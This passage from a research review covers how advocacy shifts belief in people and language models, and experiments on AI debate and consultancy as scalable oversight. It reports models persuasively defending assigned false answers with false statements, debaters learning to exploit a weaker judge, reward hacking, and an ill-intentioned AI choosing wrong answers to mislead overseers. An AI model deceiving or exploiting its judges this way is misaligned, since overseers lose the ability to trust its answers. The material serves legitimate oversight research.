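These effects are about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may choose unusually polarizing cases, or that journals may favour large effects. They also report that a 2019 replication of the 1995 bargaining experiment found effects about half as large as the originals.

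*The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. Giving participants an incentive to advocate changed their beliefs about someone's character, guilt and deserved punishment, even when the researchers paid them to be accurate. The same happened with professional lawyers, who learn in training that they can argue for a client without letting it affect their beliefs.

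The shift can also happen quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, found that law students predicted success for their randomly assigned side too often within 40 minutes of receiving it. Reminding them that prediction requires more neutrality than advocacy didn't help. Warnings also failed in the bargaining research, and together these results suggest that people need to think about specific opposing arguments rather than try to be fair in general.

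Knowing who hired them may affect expert witnesses' findings, even though they are supposed to assess the evidence rather than argue for a side. In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard measures of risk. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. Nobody had told the experts what score to reach, but they could easily guess whether their side would prefer a high or low one.

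### Why defending a side can change belief

This kind of shift can happen without rewards or loyalty. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler described experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility that someone else had chosen, and then became more confident that it was true. In one, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. People who had explained an event later rated it as more likely, even if they had known all along that it was hypothetical. Koehler argued that temporarily treating a hypothesis as true leads people to see the evidence from that point of view, which makes the alternatives harder to consider.

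This account fits the finding that listing weaknesses works, since doing so makes people consider an alternative. The debating tournaments also provide some support, because part of the shift in belief seems to have come from debaters spending more effort on arguments for their own side and then failing to allow for this. Someone who has thought of six points for a motion and two against it may conclude that the motion is strong, even though the count mostly reflects which side they spent more effort on.

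A belief produced in this way is sincere, but because the side was assigned at random, the belief is not evidence that the side is right. Advocates may not be able to tell how much of their confidence came from the evidence and how much from the role. This gives some support to the view that people can't reliably distinguish reasons they were prompted to find from reasons that persuaded them. But the debaters' beliefs shifted by only a few points at the tournaments, so most of what they believed had not come from their assignment.

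### Models that expect to win

Debating models are also too confident that they will win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning. Two well-calibrated opponents' figures should add up to about 100%, for an average of about 50%. The models averaged 72.9% after their opening speeches and 83.3% after their final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or higher.

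The models' belief in their own superior skill can't fully explain their overconfidence, because it persisted when they debated copies of themselves. The prompts told them that their opponent was equally capable, but their average estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance was exactly 50%, their estimate started there and rose to 57.1%.

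The timing of the estimates may explain part of the overconfidence. Each model had just written a speech and hadn't yet received the opponent's speech from the same round, so it always had one more speech for its own side than for the other. This could explain why the estimates were above 50%, but it less easily explains why they rose, because the advantage stayed at one speech.

Asking the models to consider how they might lose, as well as how they might win, reduced the rise in their confidence from about 10 points to 3. A similar remedy worked on the bargainers. The models still ended at 70%, so it mostly stopped their confidence from growing. Human debaters are also overconfident. In a study of American college debaters that Prasad and Nguyen cite, the average estimate was 65%, though individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

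Expecting to win a debate is different from believing the position. A lawyer may think a client is guilty and still expect an acquittal. Schwardmann and colleagues avoided confusing the two by asking about other people's debates and about facts. Prasad and Nguyen asked each model only about its own chances of winning, and they didn't measure its views on the policies before assigning sides. Their results are good evidence that models overrate a case they have just made, but don't establish that the assignment changed the models' views.

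### An essay that was assigned or apparently chosen

A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o comes closer to measuring a change of view. It adapts a classic method from psychology, in which people write an essay on one side of an issue and then report their attitude. Their attitudes tend to move towards what they wrote, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Psychologists often explain this shift as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against one's beliefs.

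Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, asked GPT-4o to write essays for or against Vladimir Putin. They sometimes assigned it a side, and at other times told it that it could write either essay but that one would be more helpful to them (Harvard Gazette, *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, 2025). They then asked it to rate Putin's overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision, telling it to treat the ratings as a separate task and to draw on its broad knowledge. The first study comprised 150 conversations (PsyPost, *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*).

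GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the position its essay argued for, and moved much further when it appeared to have chosen which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues conclude that the model has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but add that it is unclear how closely its behaviour reflects the way people's attitudes change.

A sceptic can explain both results without supposing that the model has a self-image to protect. The essay was still in the conversation when GPT-4o gave its ratings, so the model may have just stayed consistent with it. An essay that someone chose to write is also better evidence of their opinions than one they had to write, so a model that has learned this from human writing would predict more extreme ratings after a free choice. To test this explanation, researchers could show GPT-4o the same essay, attribute it to another writer, state whether that writer had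 a choice, and ask the model to predict the writer's ratings. If the pattern were similar, the model might only be predicting how people behave.

The practical effect could be much the same under either explanation. If someone has a model write a one-sided essay and then asks for its opinion in the same conversation, the opinion may lean towards the essay. Unlike a debater after a tournament, a model can start a new conversation with no trace of what it just argued.

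### Models arguing for positions they prefer

An advocate who doesn't believe the assigned side may argue less well for it. At the debating tournaments, adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched the side they had drawn. This suggests that persuading oneself of a position helps in arguing for it, though debaters who already agreed with their side may also have known more about it.

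Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, looked for a similar effect in models. They started with 300 questions with no official answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a relatively weak measure of belief, since a model can give the same answer every time without holding anything like a conviction.

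Before a debate or consultancy, the researchers asked a model to choose which side to defend. They described a judge whose personality suggested disagreement with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty before retribution faced a judge inclined towards vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side such a judge would favour, but they rarely chose to argue against their own view when the researchers gave no description. Models therefore did not always believe the side they chose, and the consultancies fell into four groups.

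| | The side matches the model's belief | The side contradicts the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The model chose the side** | It keeps its view despite the judge | It switches to suit the judge |
| **The researchers assigned the side** | It happens to receive its own view | It has to argue against its own view |

Models won more often when they argued for the side they believed, whether they chose it or the researchers assigned it. The advantage was largest for o3 and smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini. The models had read that the judge had a particular personality, but the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't have it and had instructions to be objective. Some arguments may therefore have failed because the models aimed them at the wrong audience.

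The debates produced the same pattern. Carro and colleagues scored them with Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time. When both sides prepared their speeches simultaneously, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. The researchers then rated each model separately for arguing for and against its own beliefs, and all four had higher ratings when they argued for positions they believed.

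However, the believed positions may have been easier to defend. One of the questions was whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go. If all four models say no, then "no" is the believed side in every debate on that question, and a model arguing for it both believes its answer and has the better case. The researchers had each model argue both sides, which makes the comparison between models fair but doesn't solve this problem. To separate the effect of belief from the strength of the case, they would need to compare how well two models defend the same answer when only one of them believes it.

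The judge's own opinions probably mattered too. On average, Haiku, the judge, favoured the same answer to a question in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates, regardless of who was arguing. If it shared most of the debaters' views, they would have won more often when defending those views, even with no better arguments.

In another comparison, however, the researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against it. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which was which, and it tended to rate the argument for the disbelieved side as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Arguments for the believed side were somewhat less likely to include attacks on the opponent.

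Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and can lead them to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this necessarily applies to AI. A weak position may also need more support. An advocate for taking the bribe has a lot to explain, while an advocate for refusing it can rely on what the judge already thinks. A judge may therefore find the argument for the bribe clear and well supported and still reject it.

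### People arguing against their own answers

Questions with a correct answer let researchers compare the effects of belief and truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues report four experiments on advice. In the last, some participants advised others by text chat, while GPT-5 advised the rest. Everyone first answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The researchers then assigned the advisors an answer to argue for, regardless of their original answer.

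Each advisor had five conversations with the same person. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against that person's original answer and was equally likely to defend a true or a false answer. Human advisors' success rates were similar whether they argued for their own original answer (50%) or against it (48%). But the two cases differed greatly in the truth advantage, which is how much more often an arguer persuades when the defended answer is true than when it is false.

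| Advisor | Success when arguing for the truth | Success when arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People defending their own original answer | 56% | 43% | 13 points |
| People arguing against their original answer | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

People were least persuasive when they argued for a false answer they had originally rejected. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it mentally or socially difficult to make a good case for something they think is false. On average, people were almost equally persuasive whether they argued for or against their original answer, because those who argued against it did unusually well when it had been wrong.

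The figures for people come from only 123 conversations. The difference between the two truth advantages was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), though it was significant when the researchers included every conversation in which an advisor had to change someone's mind (p = 0.029). Jones and colleagues also report that people argued for the truth about equally successfully whether they had first got the question wrong (57%) or right (55%). The poor results for disbelieved falsehoods may therefore be more reliable than the 74%.

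The questions had only two possible answers, so an advisor who argued against their own original answer was always talking to someone who had given that same answer. In the 26% group, both people had started with the right answer. Some of those questions may have been easy, which would make the false answer hard for anyone to defend, whatever they believed.

That can't explain the 74%, because in those cases both people had started with the wrong answer. Some of these advisors may have changed their minds because arguing for the true answer helped them see why it was right, much as the debaters drifted towards their assigned sides. The researchers recorded what advisors thought before the assignment but not while they were arguing, so they would have counted advisors who had changed their minds as arguing against their own answer.

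People assigned the right answer may still argue for it badly. Human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5 made false statements in only about 5% of such conversations.

### Why truth and belief coincide for the model

People often got the questions wrong, which made it possible to compare the answers they believed with those they disbelieved. Jones and colleagues note that the models could answer the questions correctly when they weren't told to argue for a side. The experiment therefore has no cases in which GPT-5 defended a false answer that it would have given itself, or a true one that it would have rejected.

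GPT-5's 15-point truth advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.06). If it is real, true answers may be easier to defend, or models may argue better for answers they already favour. These explanations have different implications for a model that believes a false answer. Under the first, the model should still find that answer harder to defend, while under the second, it could argue more persuasively for that answer than for the true one.

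The study by Carro and colleagues can't settle this because its questions had no correct answers. Researchers would need to find questions that a model consistently gets wrong, then assign it both the true answer and its own false one.

The advantage of arguing for the truth also depends on how confident the listener is. Across the first and last conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated truth advantage was only about 1 point for listeners who had been 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Most of this came from people who were confident and right, and therefore hard to talk out of their answer. True answers had no advantage when the model stated an answer without arguing for it, which suggests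 that people need to hear the reasons for a false answer before they find it less persuasive than a true one.

### When the arguer gives up

Sometimes a model openly disagrees with its assigned answer and stops defending it. Across the four experiments, models explicitly abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Nearly half of these reversals concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers used in the first three experiments, had to argue that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and the model abandoned the false answer 54% of the time.

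Models that had to change someone's mind succeeded 71% of the time if they kept to their position and 8% if they abandoned it. The cases where models abandoned their position account for a small part of the truth advantage, which weakened slightly when they were removed from the combined results and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Human advisors gave up defending their assigned answer in 6.4% of conversations, often in their first message. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. GPT-4.5 had abandoned 4.6% of its false positions, even on the questions that remained after the researchers removed the most troublesome ones. GPT-5 was no more truthful, since it made false statements in 96% of the conversations where it defended a false answer. Participants who learned that their advisor had been wrong were often unsure whether it was following instructions or had made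 an honest mistake.

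## How well judges do when the answers are assigned

The advisors in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued unopposed, and GPT-5 often convinced people of false answers. Debate experiments test whether a judge does better when an opponent argues the other side. In most of them, the researchers assign the answers.

### Why researchers assign the answers

Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can establish whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a particular setting. They illustrate the idea with questions whose full answers are too long for a judge to check. Suppose a debater says that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but the opponent can ask how many fall in each half of the range. If the debater's two figures add to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong figure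 and asks the debater to split that one too. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues also proved that a judge with limited computing time can, by judging a debate between perfect debaters, settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that this class of problems (PSPACE) is much larger than the class a judge could settle by checking one side's answer (NP). The researchers treat this as an analogy, since real debaters and judges are far from perfect.

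The example of the primes works because the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates between people, mostly about physics, in which a dishonest debater could give a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an opponent facing such an argument may do no better than random guessing.

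In the original game, both AIs can give the same answer, and then the judge's choice between them doesn't show whether the judge can recognize the truth. Michael and colleagues therefore assigned the answers, so that one debater always defended the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

Michael and colleagues gave the consultant a random answer for a different reason. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, a common way for companies to train chatbots. People rate a model's replies, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true replies from false ones, the model may learn to sound right instead of being right. In consultancy, the consultant tries to mislead the judge half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on approval might be right much more than half the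 time.

### Stories the judge can't read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. Only the arguers had read the story. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

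The researchers found that 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancy involved a dishonest consultant withholding the key evidence. That is only about 13 of 25 mistakes, but one would expect this when no opponent is there to point out omissions. In debates, the most common problem, found in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater might have avoided.

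Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet their judges learned less from each round. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's claims do little to persuade judges without supporting quotations, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it.

Judges also gave probabilities, which the researchers scored with the formula

Score = log₂ p − 0.05t.

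Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, and one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer would score −3.3 or lower. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. In consultancies they were right about three-quarters of the time, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping immediately. Their confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds outweighed what they learned.

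The researchers also had GPT-4 do the arguing. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. Surprisingly, they did better when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87% correct) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants assigned the wrong answer, by contrast, deceived judges 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 lied badly, perhaps because it was trained to be honest and helpful. Judges could infer that it had been given the wrong side if they caught it in a clumsy lie or got it to make a good case for the other answer, and even if they caught nothing, they could suspect that it was hiding something. The 13-point gap could also be due to chance, since it amounts to about five of the 76 consultancies. The result comes from a 2023 model, and GPT-5's success with false answers suggests that judges can no longer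 rely on models to lie badly.

### When arguers become more persuasive

A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends on the truth advantage. Let T be the share of true answers that the consultant persuades the judge to accept, and F the share of false ones. If the consultant defends each kind half the time, then

Accuracy = ½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F).

As a consultant, GPT-4 won over the judge 74% of the time when assigned the true answer (T) and 13% when assigned a false one (F), which makes the judge 80.5% accurate. GPT-5's rates in Jones and colleagues' experiment were 78% and 63%, which would make the judge 57.5% accurate, although the participants faced different questions and had all started on the opposite side. A consultant who always won would leave the judge right half the time. Greater persuasiveness therefore helps the judge only if it helps the consultant more with true answers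 than with false ones.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with models including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, on similar questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. To make an argument more persuasive, they had a model write up to 16 versions and another model, which didn't have the story, choose the most convincing. The table shows judges' accuracy with the most persuasive arguers.

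| Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Greater persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more in debate, and the side with the wrong answer more in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones, including by deception.

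The 54% in the table also reflects how readily the judge agreed with the consultant. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo sided with the strongest of these consultants more than 90% of the time. By the formula above, such a judge can be at most 60% accurate, because even a consultant that won every time with true answers would have to win at least 80% of the time with false ones to reach 90% overall.

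Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where arguers can give the judge verifiable evidence. If the software hadn't checked the quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was correct.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to argue, instead of choosing the best of several arguments as a substitute for training. They used a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and questions about the same kind of stories. They also retrained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to be less inclined to agree with a consultant. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to win didn't raise it.

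Training roughly doubled how much the debaters quoted from the story. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech came from their first. Their methods also worked less reliably on a judge they hadn't trained with, which suggests they had partly learned the weaknesses of their training judge.

Arnesen and colleagues then separated the possible reasons why debate helps by changing what the judge saw.

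| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results the researchers averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could respond to the other | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and seven of those points came from hearing a case for each answer, even though neither consultant knew what the other had said. Debates with one speech per side, which left no chance to respond, were as accurate as debates with two. So debate apparently didn't help here by letting one side expose the other's lies, as Irving and colleagues had proposed it would. Either these small models were poor at refuting each other or the judge made little use of their refutations.

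### Judges who could have answered alone

In all these experiments, the judge needed the arguers because only they had the story. A judge that knows less mathematics than the AI has a different problem, because it can see the whole question and still not know the answer. Kenton and colleagues included such questions among nine tasks covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying ability judged.

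When the researchers assigned the answers, judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine tasks. Debate's advantage over hearing no arguments was less consistent. On tasks where only the debaters could see the text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the text helped more. On text questions where the judge and the debaters had the same information, the results were mixed.

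| Judge | Accuracy after debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. The other two judges are closest to the situation debate is meant for, and they gained little or nothing. On questions with images, debate didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy, while consultancy made the judge significantly less accurate than when it answered alone.

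Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that making a consultant defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. A debate opponent may help mainly by undoing the harm caused by the assignment. To show that debate helps, researchers also need to compare it with the judge's unaided answer.

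Kenton and colleagues remain fairly optimistic about debate. They suggest that judges may do poorly because developers train models to answer questions rather than to weigh arguments, and that some practice at judging might help. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are now historical, but the formula for consultancy holds for any model.

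### Judges who already have a view

People judging questions about a made-up story have no prior opinion to give up, but they may have one about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the arguments, using reference sources.

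Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Among the sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

The consultancy average hides large changes in both directions. The next table shows the share of sessions in which the judge ended up accepting the consultant's answer.

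| Consultant's assigned answer | Judge agreed at the start | Judge disagreed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 75% |
| False | 81% | 51% |

Three-quarters of the judges who began with the wrong answer switched when GPT-4o argued for the right one, but half of those who began with the right answer also switched when it argued for the wrong one. Judges were 24 percentage points more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one, but this advantage was too small to make up for a consultant that was wrong about half the time.

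*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a much more capable arguer, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 participants judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. About half held a false belief about the general topic, which made them likely to misjudge the specific statement. In the main comparison, each person either read one debate or took part in one consultancy.

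People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but did not really change after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen by about nine points even if debate had only made people discard their first answer and guess. With an average of roughly 100 people per condition, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. The direction of the results agrees with the COVID-19 experiment, but together the two experiments are better evidence that an opponent prevents harm than that debate reliably leads people to the truth.

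Groups did somewhat better. When the researchers combined several people's answers into a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. People who discussed the debate before giving a final answer did no better than they had individually.

Carro and colleagues also tested model judges, comparing the judges' answers before and after they read the debates. The judges in this table had no instructions about what to believe.

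| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so the arguments could do little except confuse them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly after consultancy, from 84% to 77%. These results resemble those of Kenton and colleagues from two years earlier, even though the arguer and most of the judges were much stronger this time. Better models haven't made debate consistently useful to a model judge that can see the whole question.

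### Judging an advocate and judging an explanation

In each of these experiments, someone was justifying an answer they had been handed, and in the debates both sides were, including the side assigned the correct answer. The researchers measured how well a judge resists advocacy, with and without an opposing debater to help. They didn't test whether an argument described how the arguer would have reached the answer, and the accuracy figures don't depend on it. A debater that made up a good case for a correct answer it would have rejected helped the judge as much as one that gave its real reasons. An accuracy of 84% therefore doesn't measure how far to trust an AI's account of its own conclusion.

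The figures don't directly measure how well a judge would decide whether an AI's own answer is correct. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. With randomly assigned answers, the judge is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always agrees. If the AI instead chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 78% of the time, while someone who always agrees would be right 90% of the time. Suspicion that helps a judge when answers are assigned can lead the same judge to reject many correct answers from an AI that is usually right.

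That calculation assumes that a judge is equally likely to accept a false answer whether the AI was told to defend it or reached it by mistake. An experimenter can't test this assumption by assigning every answer at random. An AI tends to make its own mistakes on questions that are hard for it, and a judge may also be least able to notice errors on those questions.

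## Whether the AI should choose the answer it argues for

An AI's own mistakes may be harder to catch than wrong answers someone told it to defend. To find out, researchers need cases in which the AI argues for the answer it would choose. People who ask an AI for advice also want it to argue for its own answer rather than one assigned at random. The risk is that an AI with bad intentions would choose the wrong answer and argue for it well.

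### Rewarding the AI for convincing a judge

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that training can remove much of this worry. In ordinary consultancy training, researchers give the AI a randomly chosen answer to defend. A non-expert judge reads the argument and estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate becomes the AI's reward. In open consultancy, the AI picks the answer itself. After training, people ask the AI new questions and take whichever answer it picks as final.

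Suppose the best argument for the correct answer would make the judge 70% confident in it, and the best argument for the wrong answer would make the judge 55% confident in that one. An AI with hidden aims might prefer the wrong answer, but it would earn a reward of 0.55 instead of 0.70, and training strengthens whatever earns more. Roger concludes that training will push even this AI towards the truth wherever the truth is easier to defend. If both answers are equally convincing, the AI can choose the wrong one without losing any reward, whereas random assignment would produce the right one half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

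The condition has to hold for the particular question, not just on average. If the judge shares a popular misconception, the wrong answer may be the more convincing one, and the same training would push an honest AI away from the truth.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose a judge's ratings average 52 out of 100 for arguments for the truth and 48 for arguments against it, but vary between hearings with a standard deviation of 20. In a single debate, the truth would get the higher rating only about 56% of the time. An AI trained over thousands of hearings could learn that arguments for the truth average four points more, and always argue for the truth. This assumes that the AI can't predict the judge's lapses and that hearing both arguments together doesn't change how convincing each one is. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

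### Reasoning before taking a side

An AI that may choose its answer also has a reason to work on the question first. If someone tells it to argue that 391 is prime, it gains nothing by showing the judge a full search for factors, because the search would find that 17 divides 391. With random assignment, honest work supports the opposing side half the time. An AI that is free to choose does best to try every prime up to 19 and then defend the answer the search supports, and it can use the search as its argument. Roger expects this to matter most for long calculations whose results are hard to guess.

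Michael, whose group introduced consultancy, replied to Roger that debate could offer the same benefit. An AI trained through debate could reason first, choose the answer it expected to win with, and defend it against the next most promising one. Roger largely accepted this but saw a difficulty for the opposing side. An AI could generate many chains of thought and keep one that happens to reach its assigned answer, which may be a good way to justify a correct answer but could be terrible for a wrong one.

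### Convincing without an opponent

Khan, who led the experiments with more persuasive debaters, objected that the truth has no guaranteed advantage when a consultant argues alone. An AI could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose, so how convincing an argument is depends partly on the protocol. Khan added that if the truth has no advantage, assigning the AI an answer at random is safer than letting it choose, because an ill-intentioned AI would mislead whenever it could.

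Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, since each side often needs to answer the other's arguments, but thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter. The evidence on AIs arguing alone somewhat supports Khan's objection, since GPT-5's advantage when arguing for the truth in Jones and colleagues' experiment could be due to chance. Even if that average advantage is real, the false answer could be easier to defend on many questions.

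A direct test would train an AI to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its answers, and see whether it settles on the ones it believes. The training experiments described in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study used debate instead. In one, from 2026, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, models trained through debate did less reward hacking (earning rewards without doing what their trainers wanted) than models given standard training on an AI's feedback.

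Michael also explained why the original experiments assigned answers at random. Starting the judge at 50% makes it easier to see what the judge learned from the arguments, and it allows a fair comparison between consultancy and debate. Michael did not intend random assignment as a way to get answers in practice. Roger accepted random assignment as a tool for improving debate, but still thought researchers looking for the best use of an untrusted AI should compare debate with open consultancy.

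### What the choice tells the judge

A judge who knows that the AI chose its answer has two kinds of evidence, the argument and the AI's record. Let p be how often the AI's answers are right. If T and F are again how often its arguments convince the judge of true and false answers, then

P(right | convincing) = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose that T is 80% and F is 60%. With random assignment, p is 50%, so a convincing argument is right 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, of the time. If the AI chooses its answers and is right 84% of the time, the figure rises to 0.672 / 0.768, or 87.5%, even though the arguments could be word for word the same.

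| How the AI got its answer | Chance it is right after a convincing argument | Chance it is right after an unconvincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 57% | 33% |
| Choice by an AI that is right 84% of the time | 87.5% | 72% |
| Choice by an AI that is right 99% of the time | 99.2% | 98.0% |

The extra confidence also lets mistakes through. Of 100 answers chosen by the AI in the middle row, 16 are wrong, and the judge finds the arguments for about 10 of those convincing. Rejecting every unconvincing argument would catch the other 6 mistakes but also throw out about 17 correct answers, so a judge who only wants the likelier answer should accept all 100, including the 16 mistakes. Rejection would improve the judge's accuracy only if arguments for wrong answers were unconvincing more than five times as often as arguments for right answers. In this example, they are unconvincing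 only twice as often.

The bottom row shows why Roger wants the judge to ignore the choice during training. An AI that is right 99% of the time would earn 0.992 for a convincing argument and 0.980 for an unconvincing one, so the reward would hardly depend on how well it argued. A judge who trusted the AI completely would give it the maximum reward every time, so training could no longer change its behaviour. If the judge scores each argument as though a coin toss had picked the side, the rewards stay at 0.57 and 0.33.

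Roger suggests teaching the judge to do this on similar questions with known answers, using an AI that defends randomly assigned sides. The rule against lawyers vouching for their clients has a similar purpose.

### Following the AI into its mistakes

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model prefers. The preferred answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and 71% of questions with images.

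Judges tended to accept the open consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy depended on whether the consultant was right. If T and F are equal, the formula puts a judge at 84% after a convincing argument, the same as the AI's record alone would.

With open debate, judges caught many more of the model's mistakes but also rejected somewhat more of its correct answers. Because the model was usually right, the losses could cancel out the gains. On questions about hidden texts, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other questions, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with either. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate in training, where a judge who approves a model's mistakes may reinforce them.

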